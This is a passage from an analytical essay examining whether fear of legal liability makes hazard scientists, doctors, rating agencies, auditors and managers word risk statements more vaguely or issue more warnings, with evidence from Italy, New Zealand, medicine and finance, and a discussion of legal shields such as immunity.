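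The alert system was also only a few months old at the start of 2006, so officials may have issued more alerts later because they were getting used to it. About half of 2006 came after the flood, so that year is a poor baseline for behaviour before the prosecution. If fear of this prosecution caused the rise, alerts should have become less frequent after the judge dismissed the charges in September 2009, but the series ends that year. Altamura and colleagues acknowledge that four years of data are not robust.

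They described the figures less carefully. They write that alerts rose by 80% between 2006 and 2009, but their own table shows a rise of 143%. They also write that false alerts and alerts had "constantly increased", but the number of alerts did not increase in 2007, and the false-alert share did not keep increasing after that year. Their introduction mentions only the rise from 37% to 65%, and Scolobig repeated only those two figures when she cited their work in 2015. A reader who sees only those figures would probably imagine a steady rise during the legal proceedings.

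The Civil Protection Department partly funded the research under a July 2009 agreement, and its staff took part in the analysis. One of its directors was still facing charges at the time. The department had an interest in showing that prosecutions were harmful, though this doesn't make the counts wrong.

### Why alarms and written assessments respond differently

A forecaster who thinks there is a 5% chance of a flood can only issue an alert or not, or choose between a few levels, so she can't express the 5%. If she fears blame, the main thing she can change is how readily she issues an alert.

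Suppose an official who issues flood alerts expects a missed flood to be 99 times as bad for her personally as a false alert. She then protects herself best by issuing an alert whenever the chance of a flood is above 1%, because at that point the expected harm to her is the same either way (0.01 × 99 = 0.99 × 1). Suppose also that an alert costs the town a tenth of what it would save if a flood came. Alerts are then worth issuing for the town only when the chance is above 10%. When the chance is between 1% and 10%, an alert protects her but costs the town more than it saves on average.

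Fear of prosecution is likely to lower an official's threshold for issuing a warning because the best-known prosecutions have been for missed disasters. Scolobig reports that the mayor of Sarno was sentenced to five years in prison in 2013 for not ordering an evacuation before the landslides. An official can also get into trouble over a false alarm, as Bertolaso's threat to report Giuliani showed, but a missed disaster can kill people, and grieving families are more likely to demand a trial.

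Over-warning could also reinforce itself over time, because courts often judge whether someone took reasonable care by what colleagues normally do. Altamura and colleagues borrow an argument from the study of medical negligence, where doctors who order unnecessary tests can gradually make those tests the legal standard. In the same way, if most regions issue an alert at the lowest threshold, an official who uses her own judgement and waits will look careless.

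A high share of false alerts doesn't prove that officials are over-warning. If they issue an alert whenever the chance of an event reaches 10%, nine out of ten alerts issued exactly at that threshold should be false, even if the forecaster considers only public safety. In Hindustan Times' *Earlier volcano warnings could mean more false alarms*, researchers made a similar argument about volcanoes without mentioning liability. They tested a machine-learning forecaster on data from Whakaari that had not been used in training. It anticipated four of five eruptions but also produced about 15 days of false warnings a year. The researchers thought this number of false warnings could be acceptable if lives were at stake.

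They also doubted that false alarms necessarily make people stop listening and, like Shore, gave the example of tsunami warnings. But Scolobig, citing a literature review, wrote that the more false alarms people have experienced, the less they respond to warnings. Both may be right about different places. Either way, the harm from over-warning depends on how residents react as well as on how many alerts they receive.

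A forecaster can also protect herself in a written assessment by saying that intense local rain "cannot be excluded". If a flood comes, she can cite the sentence as a warning, and if the day stays dry, nobody can accuse her of raising a false alarm. An official who can only issue or withhold an alert doesn't have this option, so the same fear that makes one official issue too many alerts could make another write vague bulletins.

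Officials can still make an alert vague by issuing it for too large an area. Altamura and colleagues report that more alerts were covering entire regions, though they give no figures. They found it inconceivable that local authorities across such large areas would take every precaution each time. A mayor who receives such an alert learns little about the danger to her own town, but the official who issued it can still say he warned her.

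### Tsunami alerts and written protocols

Italy's tsunami warning centre, which became fully operational in January 2017, leaves its staff less room for either response. They work in shifts around the clock at INGV, the institute that also produces Italy's earthquake forecasts. After any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more in the Mediterranean, the person on duty must check its location and size and send a message to the Civil Protection Department within 14 minutes. A table called a decision matrix converts the earthquake's magnitude, depth and distance from the coast into an alert level for places nearby, further away and across the whole basin.

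Someone on duty might send a correct message late, or underestimate or overestimate the earthquake at first. Waves from the area around Greece typically take 40 to 60 minutes to arrive, so there is usually time to correct an early message. But after an earthquake in the Strait of Messina, waves could reach the nearest coasts in less than ten minutes, before the centre's deadline for sending a message.

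Valbonesi, Amato and Cerase (2019), in *The INGV Tsunami Alert Centre*, examined which staff could face charges over mistakes in tsunami alerts. People on shift might be charged over a missing, late or incorrect message, the officer on call over bad choices later in the alert, and members of the steering committee over poor strategic or scientific decisions. Valbonesi and colleagues complain that some Italian judges convict people for ignoring precautions that nobody had formulated until after the disaster. The centre has therefore been writing job descriptions, guidelines and protocols, partly to guide its staff and partly to give judges a standard for assessing their conduct.

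Worry about liability thus helped make the centre's procedures more explicit. A table determines the alert level, so forecasters who follow it have little room to be vague and can't lower the threshold on their own. The people who design the table can lower it, however. If they feared being blamed for a missed tsunami, they could set the alert levels higher than the science supports, which would affect every later alert. An international committee approved Italy's matrix in 2016, which provides some check on this. Valbonesi and colleagues don't report how many alerts the centre issued, so we can't tell from their study whether its staff over-warn.

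The protocol doesn't guarantee safety from prosecution either. Valbonesi and colleagues write that an operator is obliged not to apply it if he realises that it contains a mistake or doesn't suit the situation. A court might later blame him for following the protocol or for departing from it. He may have only a few minutes to decide, and most people in his position would probably follow the protocol.

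### The prosecution of GNS Science

Vagueness is easier to look for in New Zealand, because its volcanologists publish written bulletins as well as alert levels. The eruption of Whakaari on 9 December 2019 killed 22 people. GNS Science, a government-owned research institute, had no one on the island that day. In late 2020 the workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe, charged GNS and twelve other parties with health and safety offences.

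Scientists reacted to the charging of GNS Science much as their colleagues had reacted to the L'Aquila verdict. Troy Baisden of the New Zealand Association of Scientists spoke of a possible chilling effect in 1News' *Experts fear charging GNS Science could have silencing effect* (2020). The volcanologist Shane Cronin told the NZ Herald that the worst outcome would be scientists becoming "too timid to make public statements". But an article in The Spinoff suggested that volcano scientists should perhaps welcome the case, because a healthy society ought to review what science agencies do to prevent disasters.

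The charges most relevant to public statements failed. RNZ's *Whakaari eruption* (2022) reported that WorkSafe had accused the National Emergency Management Agency of not communicating the risks properly to the island's owners and the public, an offence with a maximum fine of NZ$1.5 million. In May 2022, the District Court of New Zealand (2022) ruled that the Health and Safety at Work Act imposed no such duty on the agency. GNS then applied to have its own main charge dismissed. WorkSafe offered no evidence because of the earlier ruling, and the judge dismissed the charge on 6 October 2022.

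GNS still faced a smaller charge concerning the helicopter pilots it hired to fly its scientists to Whakaari. The pilots had to wait on the island in case of an emergency. Before each visit, GNS prepared a risk assessment for its own staff, which included areas to avoid if necessary, but it had no formal process for sharing this with the pilots. In May 2023 it pleaded guilty to a reduced charge of failing to consult and coordinate sufficiently with the helicopter operators. GNS Science's *Whakaari Update* (2023) stressed that the charge had nothing to do with the eruption.

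In *WorkSafe New Zealand v Institute of Geological Nuclear Sciences Limited*, Judge Thomas (2024) fined GNS NZ$54,000. He accepted that scientists and pilots had regularly talked about the risks before or during trips. But GNS had kept no records of these conversations, and it admitted that pilots had probably not always received the full information. Consultants had recommended risk assessments for the pilots after a near miss at another site in 2012. The judge thought a formal process would have been simple and cheap.

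He also noted that the internal assessments "went far beyond" what GNS told the public through its alert levels and bulletins. The difference existed before anyone charged GNS, and it may not be defensive vagueness, since scientists about to work inside a crater need to know where they can safely stand and a family on the mainland doesn't. The judge punished GNS for keeping the information from the pilots, not for giving the public less than it gave its own staff. A volcanologist who read his decision would have reason to tell contractors more, but no obvious reason to make public bulletins vaguer.

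She could not have known any of this in 2021. From late 2020 to October 2022, GNS faced a charge that it had failed to protect people other than its own workers, and no court had yet ruled on it. If fear of liability makes volcano bulletins vague, the bulletins written in that period should be less informative than those from before and after.

### Volcano bulletins before and during the charges

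Immediately after the eruption, GNS published explicit probabilities. Scoop's *Risk of Whakaari/White Island eruption remains high* reports that GNS put the chance of another eruption within 24 hours at 50 to 60%. The Business Standard's *Why New Zealand's volcano alerts aren't forecasts* points out that GNS lowered the volcano's alert level to 2 on the same day it raised its estimate to this range. This was consistent with the rules, because the alert level describes the volcano's current activity and isn't a forecast. But an agency concerned only with avoiding blame would hardly have lowered any kind of alert three days after an eruption that fatally injured 22 people.

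By 22 January 2020 the risk was much lower. In GeoNet's *Whakaari/White Island* (2020), a bulletin from the monitoring programme GNS runs, the duty volcanologist called an eruption "very unlikely (1% chance)" in any 24-hour period during the next four weeks. The number was helpful because "very unlikely" alone could easily have misled someone planning to spend those four weeks near the crater. If the chance was 1% each day and the days were independent, the chance of at least one eruption in that time was 1 − 0.99<sup>28</sup>, or about 25%.

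While GNS was facing the main charge, another volcano, Ruapehu, showed signs of unrest. GeoNet's *Moderate volcanic unrest continues at Mt Ruapehu* (2022), a bulletin of 14 June, gave no percentages. The volcanologist wrote that no eruption was the most likely outcome over the next four weeks, that a minor one was possible, and that a larger one affecting the summit area was the next most likely. He called a prolonged or much larger eruption "very unlikely". A month earlier, in RNZ's *'Minor eruptive activity' predicted for Mt Ruapehu* (2022), a GNS volcanologist had given a similar ranking for the coming four weeks.

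A ranking is less informative than a set of probabilities, because "no eruption" could be the most likely outcome with a chance of 51% or of 99%, and a skier would want to know which. So at first sight, GNS became vaguer once it faced prosecution.

The comparison can't support that conclusion, though. Whakaari had just killed people, and authorities may have needed a number to decide whether anyone could land there to recover the bodies. Ruapehu had not erupted, and its lake was cooling. GNS may also have been less confident in its estimates for Ruapehu, since the volcanologist wrote that he was uncertain what was driving the unrest. The Ruapehu bulletin was more explicit than the January 2020 one about what an eruption might do. It compared the possible eruptions with those of 1969, 1995–96 and 2007, and explained that eruptions are usually more likely at alert level 2 than at level 1. Someone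 trying to be vague would probably have left those details out.

Alert levels can also stay high for reasons other than fear of liability. 1XX's *Gas Emissions Continue to Decline at Whakaari* reported that Earth Sciences New Zealand was keeping Whakaari at level 2, although activity seemed low, because it had no working instruments on the island and couldn't tell level 1 from level 2. An outsider might mistake this for over-warning. The law could have contributed indirectly, by making an employer slower to send people back to repair the equipment. In *Primary charge dismissed* (2022), GNS Science said it was working on a plan to return safely. But the deaths of 22 people were reason enough to be careful, even without a prosecution.

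A fair test would compare bulletins about the same volcano at similar levels of unrest, issued before the charges, while they were pending and after October 2022. The comparison would be blind, like the one suggested for Italian earthquake statements. Similar comparisons would be worth making for warnings issued in Chile after the 2010 tsunami, in Japan after the 2014 eruption of Mount Ontake and in Spain after the Valencia floods of October 2024.

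In New Zealand, GNS's internal risk assessments would show what its scientists thought when their colleagues' lives depended on their judgment. If the assessments gave probabilities that the public bulletins left out only while the charge was pending, legal fear would be a likely cause. Assessments written after the sentencing may be more guarded, because GNS now has to expect helicopter companies, and possibly a court, to read them.

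## How liability affects wording in medicine, auditing and finance

A volcano observatory issues too few bulletins for anyone to separate the effect of a prosecution on its wording from the effect of changes in the volcano. Doctors, company managers, credit rating agencies and auditors each make the same kind of statement thousands of times. The law sometimes changes on a known date for everyone in one of these groups, or exposes some members to lawsuits and not others. Researchers have used these differences mostly to study conduct, such as how many tests a doctor orders. The few who have examined wording have seldom compared people with different legal exposure, so even a very large study of wording may reveal little about the effect of liability.

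### Hedging in medical reports

A radiologist reads a scan and writes a report for the doctor who requested it. *The rules of actionable reporting* (McCoubrie, 2026) distinguishes appropriate expressions of uncertainty in these reports from hedging, which it treats as evasive statements that let the writer avoid commitment. Hedging in this sense is close to defensive vagueness.

Callen, Dupont and colleagues (2020), in *Between Always and Never*, wrote a program to search the conclusions of 642,569 radiology reports for terms such as "likely", "could" and "non-specific". The reports came from one teaching centre in San Francisco and dated from 2011 to 2015. About 34% contained at least one such term. Individual radiologists used them in 20% to 55% of their reports, although they all worked under the same malpractice law.

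Some of this range reflects what the radiologists were looking at. The terms appeared in 55% of chest reports but only 30% of those from the general service. Radiologists within the same subspecialty also differed, and years of experience did not explain the difference, though only 20 of the 171 radiologists read enough scans for that comparison. Habit and temperament probably matter a good deal. Fear could still contribute if some radiologists worry more than others about the same law, but Callen and colleagues did not measure how much they worried.

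Their program cannot tell whether a radiologist's uncertainty is honest. A radiologist who writes "Findings could represent pneumonia" may know no more than that. Two radiologists checked samples of the reports and agreed with the program on 91% and 84% of them, but they were asked only to spot uncertainty or hedging, not to distinguish the two. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* lists fear of legal trouble as only one reason for hedging, along with real uncertainty, difficult cases and a wish to soften the impact of a finding.

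*Malpractice and Patient Safety Concerns*, a survey of 160 dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin disease from tissue samples, comes closer to linking wording with liability. Of those surveyed, 85% said worry about malpractice led them to add caveats about a lesion's difficulty to their reports, and 89% said they did so for patient safety, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap was much wider for ordering extra laboratory tests, which 71% said they did because of malpractice worries and 90% for safety. Relative to concern for patients, legal worry may therefore matter more for caveats than for other precautions.

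However, someone who added one caveat all year counts the same in this survey as someone who added one every day. A caveat about a difficult lesion may also be accurate. Most of these pathologists cited concern for the patient as well as liability, so they might have written the caveat anyway.

A British sonographer, who carries out ultrasound scans and reports on them, gave the most direct description of defensive vagueness: "If medical legal wasn't an issue, I would be more decisive." He was one of six National Health Service sonographers interviewed for *Sonographers' perspectives towards the increase in medico-legal litigation* (Watkin-Bennett and White, 2026). All six said that fear of litigation influenced how they worked, and many felt they had to use ambiguous language in reports to reduce their legal risk. But they had volunteered through an advertisement on a researcher's own social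 media accounts, and sonographers who worry about litigation are probably more likely to respond. The study also did not compare their reports with what they believed when they wrote them.

McCoubrie, a radiologist in Bristol, writes that hedging does not protect radiologists against liability, though he cites only one article for this. He also reports that most claims over poor communication arise because a radiologist did not stress how urgent or unexpected an abnormality was. A patient's lawyer could use a vague report as evidence of this failure. Hedging may also harm the patient, since doctors are more likely to follow a radiologist's recommendation when it is unconditional.

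McCoubrie also describes defensive radiologists who over-warn by flagging every abnormality, alerting several people and advising further investigation "just in case". He cites research suggesting that hospitals would have to attach an alert to nearly half of all emergency reports if they fully applied the American College of Radiology's categories. A radiologist can write an evasive report and also flag it as urgent, so fear of liability could produce both vagueness and over-warning in the same document.

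### Diagnoses that err on the severe side

A diagnosis is a statement about risk, and some pathologists say that concern about liability affects theirs. *Malpractice Concerns, Defensive Medicine, and the Histopathology Diagnosis of Melanocytic Skin Lesions* (Titus, Reisch and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 207 pathologists in ten American states who examine moles and possible melanomas. Fifty-seven (27.5%) said that malpractice concerns pushed them towards a more severe diagnosis, while only three said they were pushed towards a milder one.

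This is over-warning if the pathologist reports something worse than she believes is there. Pathologists have a clear incentive to do so, because a missed melanoma is the most common reason for a malpractice claim against them. But Titus and colleagues asked only about the direction of the influence, so their figure does not show how many diagnoses changed. A pathologist might have answered yes because of a few borderline lesions. *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice* also overstates their percentage, giving it as "nearly one-third".

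Having been sued made no clear difference. About 30% of the pathologists who had never faced a malpractice suit reported being pushed towards more severe diagnoses, compared with 25% of those sued over a mole or melanoma, although that group had only 12 people. Experience in reading these lesions mattered more. Among pathologists with less than 20 years of experience, 35% reported being pushed this way, compared with 11% of the rest. The more experienced pathologists may have learned that lawsuits are rarer than they feared, or they may be more confident in their diagnoses.

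### Defensive testing and what doctors say about it

Most research on defensive medicine measures tests, referrals and spending rather than wording. Titus and colleagues cite national surveys in which 88% to 91% of American physicians say they take such precautions to reduce their risk of being sued. But doctors may misjudge their own motives, and a study of breast screening shows why this matters.

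*Does Litigation Influence Medical Practice?* (Elmore, Taplin and colleagues, 2005) compared radiologists' views on malpractice with how often they recalled women for more tests after a screening mammogram. *Concerns about medical malpractice suits may lead to more diagnostic mammograms*, a summary of the study, reports that 76% of the 124 radiologists were concerned about the effect of lawsuits on mammography. More than half said their concern had moderately or greatly increased how often they recommended a biopsy. But the study found no direct association between radiologists' concern and their actual recall rates, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast rads believe malpractice fears prompt more recalls*.

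Carl D'Orsi, one of the researchers, suggested in AuntMinnie's *Part II* that almost all radiologists were probably reading defensively, so there was no relaxed group to compare them with. That is possible, but the result would be the same if concern had no effect on recalls. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed some radiologists who could not be sued. The survey about caveats has the same difficulty, since nobody checked the pathologists' answers against their reports.

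These radiologists also overestimated their risk of being sued. DOTmed's *Radiologists Overestimate Their Overall Risk of Malpractice Lawsuits in Breast Imaging* reports that in 2002 they put their chance of being sued within five years at 41%, whereas only 8% had reported a claim in the previous five years. In 2006 the figures were 35% and 10%. This supports the earlier suggestion that assessors may respond to an imagined legal risk, and these radiologists had far more cases to learn from than any seismologist has.

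*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared patients who could sue over negligent care with patients who could not. Active-duty members of the US armed forces had no right to sue over negligent care at a military facility, but their family members did, and anyone could sue a civilian hospital. When a base hospital closed, active-duty patients who moved to a civilian hospital gained the right to sue, while their families could sue both before and after. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) notes that such comparisons between similar patients are rare.

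Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that immunity from liability reduced inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Much of the difference seemed to come from fewer diagnostic tests, according to *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study. This is the best medical evidence that liability changes behaviour, but it covers only what doctors did, and those who ordered fewer tests may have worded their reports just as cautiously as before.

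Researchers could use the same hospitals to study wording. A military radiologist reads scans of soldiers, who could not sue under that rule, and of their spouses, who could. Callen and colleagues' program could count the uncertainty terms in the radiologist's reports on both groups, after matching patients by age and type of scan. If the radiologist hedged more for spouses, fear of being sued would be the most likely reason. Researchers could also study how wording shifts when state laws change. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes a study of 30 years of radiology claims, published in August 2026, in which the pattern of claims varied with each state's legal environment.

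### Earnings forecasts under different legal threats

Company managers often forecast their firm's profits, and they choose how exact to be. A manager might say that next year's profit will be $2.00 a share, between $1.80 and $2.20, or only that it should grow. Researchers can measure the width of such a range without interpreting any prose, so these forecasts are a promising place to look for vagueness.

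Canadian managers have traditionally had less reason than American managers to fear lawsuits from shareholders. If fear of lawsuits makes managers vague, American companies should give wider ranges in their forecasts than similar Canadian companies. They might also forecast less often, since a manager who fears being wrong can decline to forecast. But the two countries' companies and investors also differ in other ways, so a change in the law that affects some companies more than others is better evidence.

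According to an American Accounting Association press release, *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, a study in the association's journal The Accounting Review, examined how companies' forecasts changed after a court decision made it harder for people who bought shares abroad to sue in American courts. Companies with a larger share of their trading on foreign exchanges lost more of their legal exposure. These companies cut back more than others on forecasts, both in whether they issued any and in how many they issued. In this case, less legal exposure led to fewer forecasts, the opposite of a chilling effect.

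If a manager learns in March that profits will be disappointing but says nothing until July, everyone who buys shares in between pays too much and may later sue the company for hiding the bad news. An early forecast shortens that period and reduces the possible damages. A scientist who has no duty to speak doesn't face this pressure to disclose early, although an official with a duty to warn might.

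The finding covers how often managers forecast but not how precise their forecasts are. A manager who wanted credit for warning shareholders early without committing herself could issue more forecasts and make each one vaguer.

### Credit ratings after 2010

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's express it on a fixed scale from AAA down to D, for default. Ratings of BBB− or better are "investment grade" and the rest are "speculative". An agency can't make a rating vague by adding qualifications to the letters, but it can choose a lower rating, so liability might lead it to over-warn.

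In July 2010, after many highly rated mortgage investments had failed, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. Until then, credit rating agencies had usually defeated lawsuits by arguing that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. An investor had to show that the agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was accurate. Under the new law, an investor had to show only that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation. The law also made it easier for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, to penalise agencies.

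Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared 18,606 rating announcements from before the Act with 8,019 from the two years after it, all for bonds issued by American non-financial companies. After adjusting for differences in the companies' finances, they found that the odds of a speculative rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act. The odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high, an increase of about 14 percentage points in probability.

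Without these adjustments, the figures show the opposite. The average rating rose from BB+ to BBB−, and the share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2%. The economy was recovering, and companies had higher profits and less debt. Dimitrov and colleagues claim that ratings improved less than these stronger finances would justify. That claim depends on how well their model captures the improvement in companies' finances.

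"False warning" is also a harsh term for what Dimitrov and colleagues counted, which was any speculative rating on a bond that did not default within a year. Most speculative bonds don't default that quickly, and an agency that rates one BB+ isn't predicting that it will. Almost every speculative rating therefore counts as false, so the second result nearly repeats the first. The gap between the two estimates, 1.19 and 1.84, suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of model. They still found an increase when they allowed two years for a default, and when they counted only ratings of B+ or lower.

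They also looked at whether investors took downgrades less seriously. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies are in trouble. An agency downgrades 80 of these and 20 of the 900 sound ones, so a downgraded company has an 80% chance of being in trouble. If fear of lawsuits makes the agency downgrade 90 troubled companies and 90 sound ones, it misses fewer troubled companies, but a downgraded company now has only a 50% chance of being in trouble. Bond prices should then fall less after each downgrade.

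A downgrade reduced a bond's price by an average of 1.02% before the law and 0.65% afterwards, while the response to upgrades stayed the same. The company's share price fell by 2.46% before and 1.25% afterwards, though this difference was only weakly significant. But the earlier period included the financial crisis, when investors may have been quicker to panic. Agencies also changed ratings by fewer steps at a time after 2010, which by itself would make the average reaction smaller.

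The effects were concentrated in industries where Fitch, the third large agency, had little business. The odds of a speculative rating in those industries were 2.27 times as high after the law as before it, while the odds in other industries did not change significantly. Dimitrov and colleagues reason that Moody's and Standard & Poor's protected their reputations most carefully where they faced the least competition, because they had the most future income to lose there. This pattern makes the business cycle a less likely explanation, unless the cycle affected those industries differently. It also suggests that liability mattered mainly when an agency had a valuable reputation at stake. Public anger over the crisis threatened reputations too, so it may have contributed to the change. However, the researchers found that ratings grew more conservative as the law became more certain to pass,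 which supports their view that the law itself played a part.

Dodd-Frank also removed the exemption that had let companies share confidential information with rating agencies, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating Issuance* (2017) explains. If agencies learned less in private, investors would learn less from their downgrades even if nobody feared a lawsuit, though the agencies said the change was unlikely to matter much. The act also required rating symbols to mean the same thing for every type of investment, so agencies had to review their methods, according to a Brookings paper on the impact of Dodd-Frank (2018).

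Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam reached a different conclusion about Dodd-Frank in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*. They also examined how market prices responded to rating changes, but found that ratings became more informative after the law, except for highly complex assets. Complexity does not obviously explain the disagreement, because Dimitrov and colleagues chose corporate bonds partly because they are a fairly uniform type of investment. Evidence from an earlier law doesn't settle the question either. Dimitrov and colleagues cite research in which agencies became both more timely and more accurate after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which also followed a financial scandal.

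If the agencies did over-warn, they harmed companies they rated. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, estimate that low-rated companies cut their borrowing and investment after the law, compared with similar unrated companies. They attribute the cuts to the companies' fear of a further downgrade.

Another part of Dodd-Frank made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in the official documents for a new bond. In the clearest response to liability, the agencies refused to let issuers include the ratings. The market for bonds backed by bundles of loans then froze, and the regulator suspended the rule for those bonds. The timing leaves little doubt about the cause, which is rare in research on liability. The agencies withheld ratings only from the documents that exposed them to this liability and kept publishing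 them elsewhere.

### Auditors' warnings that a company may fail

An auditor checks a company's accounts and, if necessary, issues a "going-concern warning" that the company may not survive the coming year. American auditing standards require the phrase "substantial doubt" and prohibit softening it with conditional language. An auditor who thinks a company has a 30% chance of failing can't say so in the warning. She can mainly change how readily she issues it.

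Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor is deciding whether to warn investors that a client may fail. If the company failed without a warning, a lawsuit would cost her firm $10 million. An unnecessary warning would cost it $500,000 in fees, because the client would find another auditor. If she considers only her firm's finances, she should warn whenever the chance of failure is above 0.5 ÷ (10 + 0.5), or about 5%. If the law limited damages to $2 million, she would wait until the chance was above 0.5 ÷ (2 + 0.5), or 20%. Greater liability would therefore give investors more warnings, including more about companies that survive.

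An auditor's fee gives her a reason not to issue a warning about a client, and without any liability she might stay silent even about a company she expected to collapse. Some increase in warnings under liability could therefore correct for that silence. A warning can also contribute to a company's failure by frightening lenders, so a collapse doesn't prove that the auditor was right.

To test whether a legal change makes auditors over-warn, researchers could compare two figures before and after it: the share of warned companies that then failed, and the share of failed companies that had received a warning. If liability makes auditors over-warn, the first share should fall and the second should rise. This would be a better test than counting warnings, which would repeat the problem with Italy's weather alerts because auditors should issue more warnings in a recession.

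### Paid professionals and unpaid scientists

Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds and prefer high ratings, and an auditor's client prefers not to receive a warning. Fear of being sued for optimism may partly offset the pressure to please these clients. An unpaid scientist on a public panel has no such client, although officials may want reassurance, as they did at L'Aquila. If she starts from her honest belief, the same fear is more likely to make her over-warn than to correct a bias.

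The rating agencies kept their ratings out of one type of document and stayed in business because they earned fees elsewhere. An unpaid panellist has even less to lose by withdrawing, so the finding about silence probably applies more strongly to her.

Doctors who fear being sued can order more tests, a precaution that hazard scientists mostly lack. A worried pathologist can run another test or ask for a second opinion and still write a clear report. A seismologist can ask for more monitoring or consult colleagues, but during an earthquake swarm she may have to speak before either helps. Fear of liability might therefore affect wording more in earthquake bulletins than in medical reports, in which case the medical evidence would underestimate its effect on seismologists.

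Doctors and rating agencies risk paying damages when they are sued, whereas the L'Aquila scientists faced prison. The pathologists in Titus and colleagues' survey read an average of 125 moles and melanomas a month. A scientist may make only one important public risk statement in her career, so she has almost no experience from which to learn how often such statements lead to lawsuits.

Dimitrov and colleagues drew on a theoretical model by the economist Stephen Morris for an explanation of the credit rating results that does not depend on fees. In the model, a social scientist advises a policymaker on affirmative action. Even if she believes the policy is a mistake, she recommends it because she worries that the policymaker will otherwise think her racist and ignore her in future. The policymaker understands this incentive and so learns nothing from her recommendation.

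A hazard scientist who feared that a low probability would make her look complacent could reason in the same way and might raise her figure. Officials who suspected this would discount it. If Dimitrov and colleagues are right, the credit agencies' fixed scale did not prevent a similar problem. Requiring a panel to publish a number would prevent empty phrases, but the number could still be higher than its members believe.

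### The results by field

The table shows the direction of each result. None of the first five rows compares people under different laws, so those results can't isolate the effect of liability.

| Field | Legal change or difference | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports (Callen and colleagues) | None | Uncertainty terms in 642,569 reports | Wide variation under one law; effect of liability not tested |
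| Skin pathology reports (*Malpractice and Patient Safety Concerns*) | None | Pathologists' own accounts of adding caveats | Possibly vaguer wording |
| Ultrasound reports (Watkin-Bennett and White) | None | Interviews with six sonographers | Vaguer wording, by their own account |
| Skin cancer diagnoses (Titus and colleagues) | None | Pathologists' own accounts of their diagnoses | More warnings, by the account of 27.5% |
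| Breast screening (Elmore and colleagues) | None; radiologists differed in how much they worried | Recall rates (conduct only) | No effect found |
| Military hospitals (Frakes and Gruber) | Some patients could not sue | Inpatient spending (conduct only) | About 5% less spending under immunity; wording not measured |
| Earnings forecasts (American Accounting Association) | A court decision reduced some companies' exposure | Whether and how often companies issued forecasts | Fewer statements when exposure fell |
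| Corporate bond ratings (Dimitrov and colleagues) | Greater liability from 2010 | Rating levels, defaults and price reactions | More warnings, after adjusting for companies' finances |
| Ratings and asset complexity (Jankowitsch and colleagues) | The same law | Price reactions to rating changes | More informative ratings, except for complex assets |
| Ratings in documents for new bonds (Dimitrov and colleagues) | Liability as experts from 2010 | Whether agencies consented to the use of their ratings | Fewer statements |
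| Auditing | Greater liability for missing a failure | Nothing; a prediction from the invented example | More warnings expected |

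## Whether legal protection makes assessors more explicit

If fear of liability makes assessors vague or alarmist, a legal shield, meaning any rule that reduces their legal exposure, should bring their statements closer to what they believe. But many shields apply only to lawsuits for damages, so they would not have protected the L'Aquila scientists, who faced prison.

### Four kinds of shield

An assessor with immunity can have a case dismissed before a court decides whether she was careless. Under an indemnity, the case goes ahead, but someone else, usually her employer or the government, pays the damages and legal costs. Privilege protects statements made on certain occasions, such as a witness's evidence in court, and she may lose it if she repeats them elsewhere. A safe harbour protects her only if she has met conditions set in advance, such as publishing the method behind her forecast.

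| Shield | What happens to the case | Whether it would have stopped the L'Aquila prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | The court dismisses it | Only if the immunity covered criminal charges |
| Indemnity | It goes ahead, and someone else pays | No |
| Privilege | It fails if she spoke on a protected occasion | Only if the privilege covered criminal charges and the commission's meeting; probably not for De Bernardinis's television interview |
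| Safe harbour | It fails if she met the conditions | Only if the safe harbour covered criminal charges and the defendants had met its conditions |

David Spiegelhalter, whose rules for giving advice Nerlich reproduced, pointed out that even a British adviser's indemnity would not cover a criminal prosecution like the Italian one. He also found that outside experts could not count on an indemnity when they advised bodies such as hospital trusts. The people asking for advice rarely made the adviser's legal position a priority.

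The American laws on hazard warnings mostly concern civil lawsuits, but lawmakers can extend immunity to criminal cases, as the UN does for what its experts on mission say in their work.

### American immunity for hazard warnings

Historically, nobody could sue an American government without its consent. *Earthquake Hazards and Local Government Liability* (Margerum, 1979), a study by an association of San Francisco Bay Area governments, describes how this protection shrank. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the federal government when its employees carelessly injure them. The government kept its immunity for discretionary acts, which involve policy judgement rather than routine operations. This immunity would probably cover a decision about whether to warn a town, but might not cover misreading an instrument.

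Rex Baum of the US Geological Survey told EARTH Magazine that the Disaster Relief Act of 1974 also gives the federal government and its employees some protection over warnings of geological hazards. Michael Gerrard, a law professor at Columbia University, said that someone who makes a wrong prediction in good faith is ordinarily not liable in the United States.

California has a more specific law. When Margerum was writing, the state had recently given its governor immunity for issuing or withholding an earthquake warning. The immunity did not appear to cover anyone else, so scientists who gave the governor a careless estimate might still have been liable. Margerum recommended also protecting state agencies and the members of the California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, including when they gathered and evaluated the facts.

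*Section 955.1* of the California Government Code (2023) protects the state, its agencies and its employees from liability for injuries resulting from an earthquake warning or the lack of one, and for mistakes in the evaluation beforehand. Its stated aim is to let agencies act responsibly "without fear of consequent financial liabilities". The section covers false alarms and missed earthquakes equally, so it gives officials no legal reason to prefer one to the other. It contains no exception for bad faith or gross negligence.

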